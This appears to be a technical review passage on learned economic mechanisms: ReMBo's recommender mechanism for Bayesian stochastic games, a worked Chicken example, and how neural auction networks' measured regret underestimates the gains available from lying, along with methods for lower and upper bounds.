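Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, use two-level search to design a mechanism that only gives advice. They compare it to a navigation app that asks drivers where they are going and suggests routes. A stochastic game is an MDP in which several agents act at once, and "Bayesian" means that each agent has a private type drawn from a known distribution. The mechanism, ReMBo, collects the agents' types once and publicly recommends a policy to each. It makes no payments and takes no further part after the recommendations.

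Agents can report a false type, ignore the advice or refuse to report at all. The first two can work together, as when a driver names a false destination so that the app clears a road, then takes that road. Guresti and colleagues therefore measure them jointly. Let M(θ) be the recommendations for types θ, and Uᵢ agent i's total discounted reward over the game, given its true type. Its gain from deviating is

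Gᵢ = E[ max Uᵢ(π′, M₋ᵢ(θ′, θ₋ᵢ)) − Uᵢ(M(θ)) ],

where the maximum covers every false type θ′ and every policy π′. The mechanism is approximately truthful if no agent's Gᵢ exceeds ε. This ε covers the whole game, averages over types, and assumes that the other agents report honestly and follow the advice. Let Oᵢ be the corresponding gain from staying out. The search maximizes

E[total reward] − λ₁ × ΣGᵢ − λ₂ × ΣOᵢ.

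The search can therefore accept a penalty for violating truthfulness in exchange for higher welfare. One of the test games, a repeated version of Chicken, shows this trade-off. Each of the two players is either cautious or a risk-taker, and in every round each chooses to give way or dare.

| Own action | Other player's action | Cautious player gets | Risk-taker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give way | Give way | 2 | 1 |
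| Give way | Dare | 1 | 0 |
| Dare | Give way | 3 | 3 |
| Dare | Dare | 0 | 1 |

If both types are equally likely, we can compare two rules exactly. The figures are per round.

| Types of players 1 and 2 | Rule with the highest total payoff | Rule that also weighs incentives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cautious | 1 gives way, 2 dares (total 4) | Same |
| One of each | The cautious player gives way (total 4) | Same |
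| Both risk-takers | 1 gives way, 2 dares (total 3) | Both dare (total 2) |
| Average total payoff | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| Sum of both players' gains Gᵢ | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Under the first rule, a risk-taker told to give way to another risk-taker gets 0 but would get 1 by daring. A cautious player 2 who faces a risk-taker can also raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by claiming to be a risk-taker, because the mechanism then tells player 1 to give way. The second rule removes both incentives but lowers the average payoff by 0.25. If the two penalties have equal weights of at least 1, no deterministic rule does better.

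The remaining 0.5 comes from pairs of cautious players, where player 1 can claim to be a risk-taker and get 3 instead of 1. No deterministic rule can eliminate every gain. To ensure that nobody gains by ignoring advice, the rule must tell a cautious player to give way to a risk-taker, and one of two cautious players to give way to the other. The one who gives way to another cautious player can then gain by posing as a risk-taker. So ε stays above zero here even though there is no noise and the designer knows every payoff.

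To discourage players from staying out, the mechanism can have the other player dare. The one who stays out then gets at most 1, while the second rule gives everyone at least 1. But a cautious player who carries out this threat against a risk-taker gets 0, and would get 1 by giving way. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not want to carry out such punishments, but argue that the policies are computer code, which agents would find hard to rewrite during play.

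### Training and results

In larger games, the designer cannot list every deviation. Retraining each agent after every small change to the mechanism would also take too long, so ReMBo trains everything together.

1. It simulates games with random types and stores the results in one shared record.
2. From this record, neural networks learn to estimate what each agent gets by being honest and obedient, by lying or disobeying, and by staying out.
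3. ReMBo adjusts the mechanism to increase total reward and to reduce any amount by which the second or third estimate exceeds the first.
4. It repeats these steps, updating the estimates as the mechanism changes.

Guresti and colleagues compared ReMBo with three standard methods that maximize total reward and ignore incentives. Besides Chicken, they used Stag Hunt, a repeated game in which players either cooperate for a large prize or take a small one alone. They also used a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, where one lane is three times as slow as the other, and two road networks with ten drivers each. They weighted the incentive penalties 20 to 100 times as heavily as total reward.

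Guresti and colleagues report the results as graphs, without a table of values. In the two repeated games, the standard methods achieved the highest total reward, with ReMBo fairly close behind. In Chicken, however, agents could gain several times as much by deviating from the standard methods' recommendations as from ReMBo's. In the lane-changing game, ReMBo usually achieved both a higher total reward and better incentives. On the road networks, its incentives were better in every comparison, but its total reward was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Guresti and colleagues suspect that the shared record helps because it includes unusual behavior that the standard methods would rarely try.

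The incentive results are most convincing for the repeated games, where the researchers checked every possible deviation. In the other settings, they used the neural networks' own estimates at the end of training. ReMBo had trained the mechanism to make those estimates look good, so the mechanism may have learned to exploit their errors. Independently searching for profitable deviations against the finished mechanism would be a stronger test.

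### Measured regret in learned auctions

Researchers who design auctions with neural networks have studied this testing problem in more detail. Even for two bidders and two items, nobody knows which truthful auction earns the most revenue. RegretNet, a network that Dütting and colleagues introduced, takes bids as input and outputs who gets what and what each bidder pays. Its training increases revenue and penalizes a quantity called regret:

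rgtᵢ(v) = max uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ),

where vᵢ is bidder i's true values, v₋ᵢ is the other bidders' reports, uᵢ is i's utility and the maximum covers every possible bid b. This regret is a bidder's gain from lying in one auction, not the learner's regret over many rounds.

A computer cannot try every false bid, so it starts from some false bids and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. Measured regret is the gain from the best false bid this search finds, usually averaged over many sets of true values. The true regret may be higher, because the search can stop at a false bid that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

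In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) modified RegretNet so that an exact optimization program could find the best lie for a given set of true values. On average, the usual search found only about 60 to 80 percent of the true regret. For one bidder and two items, truthful auctions are known to earn at most 0.55, but their networks earned 0.57 to 0.59 from honest bids. Some of that revenue therefore depended on bidders not using the lies available to them.

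### Searches that miss most of the gain

In *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (January 2026), You, Zhuang and colleagues retested several published auction networks with a stronger search and reported much larger errors. In the table, each item is worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

| Network | Bidders | Items | Regret by the original test | Regret by the stronger search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
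| RegretNet | 3 | 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 3 | 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 3 | 10 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |
| RegretFormer, strict regret limit | 2 | 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0183 |

RegretNet's original test held up because it used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps from each, whereas RegretFormer's used a single starting point. The third row shows a 70-fold increase and the last row more than a 400-fold one. RegretFormer had also appeared to earn the most revenue with three bidders and ten items, at 6.18 compared with about 5.55 for the other two. That comparison assumes honest bids, which is hard to justify when lying is so profitable.

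You et al. also derived a lower bound on true regret. Lies about a single item are among the lies a bidder can tell, so its best lie overall must gain at least as much as its best single-item lie. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids per item, a computer can check every single-item lie in 10,000 trials, whereas checking every combination of bids would take 10³⁰. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound is 0.0022, so the original figure of 0.0016 was too low.

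Their proposed repair uses the single-item lies to guide the search.

1. Find the best false bid for each item while keeping the other bids honest.
2. Start one search from all these false bids together, and one from each of them separately.
3. For networks that are hard to search, add random starting points and slightly altered versions of the honest and false bids.
4. Improve every starting point by small steps and keep the best result.

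In small auctions, this method's result came within about 0.00001 of that of an exhaustive search. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it found as much regret in 1.2 hours as a search from 1,000 random starting points found in 217 hours.

The repaired figure is still a lower bound, because a better lie may not have been found. You et al. also propose a quick estimate that adds up the gains from the best single-item lies, but as they note, this sum can be far too low. Suppose a bidder values each of two items at 0.8, and the auction sells the bidder both for 1.2 if either bid is at least 0.5, but for 0.6 otherwise. Lowering only one bid below 0.5 saves nothing, so the estimate is zero, even though lowering both would save the bidder 0.6.

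### Ways to get an upper bound

Curry and colleagues' exact method gives an upper bound, but only for one set of true values at a time. With two bidders and three items, each check took nearly three minutes on average, so the method would be hard to use for ten items. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) covers a continuous range of values by dividing it into intervals and proving a bound for each whole interval. Where its assumptions fail, it too gives only an estimate.

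For known auction rules, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, test a finite set of true values and false reports against sampled bids from the other agents, then prove a bound on how much the test could have missed. This is difficult because a tiny increase in a bid may win the auction, which makes utility jump. If values are spread smoothly enough, few of these jumps fall close together, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Their bounds cover standard formats such as first-price auctions. An and Du list a reliable upper bound for large neural auctions as an open problem.

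A designer can avoid the problem by restricting the search to truthful rules, as with sequential prices. *GemNet* (2024) does this for auctions with several bidders and items. A network gives each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that does not depend on that bidder's bid, and the bidder receives the option that is best for it according to its bid. A false bid cannot get the bidder a better option, because the menu stays the same. Two bidders' best options could include the same item, so the method adjusts the prices after training to prevent this.

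### A proved ε and a measured ε

The gain from a lie found by search is a lower bound on the most an agent can gain by lying. A theorem can establish an upper bound, ε, if its assumptions hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes gains found by training a single agent to exploit the others as upper bounds, but they are lower bounds.

| | Proved ε | Measured ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
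| What it rests on | The assumptions of a model | The strength of a search for lies |
| Lies it covers | Every lie the model allows | The lies the search tried |
| What it can miss | Behavior the model excludes, such as a seller who understates its value | A better lie than the search found, or true values nobody sampled |
| How it can mislead | The bound may be far above the real gain | The estimate may be far below the real gain |

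Current work shows the weaknesses of a measured ε. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reports that a bidder's relative regret stays below 4 percent. The test covered nine true values and bids in steps of 0.05, with the rival's bid held at 0.3 and results averaged over five trials. It could miss a profitable bid between two steps, or one that is profitable only when the rival bids something other than 0.3. Neither kind of ε usually covers agents who lie together, or who lie now to change the rule that a learning platform uses later.

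An outsider measuring ε also needs access to the rule, which a platform may keep secret. *DIML* (2026) tries to reconstruct an unknown mechanism from the behavior of agents who are learning to play under it. An auditor could then search the reconstructed mechanism for profitable lies, although any error in the reconstruction would add to the errors of the search.

Search would also be useful for mechanisms that already have proofs. It could show whether any lie gains nearly as much as the loose bound allows for VCG-Learn, the cloud-pricing algorithm. It could also find mistakes in proofs, such as overlooking the gain from understating in the noise-free recommendation mechanism. With three sellers and a short run, a computer could have found that lie by trying every strategy.
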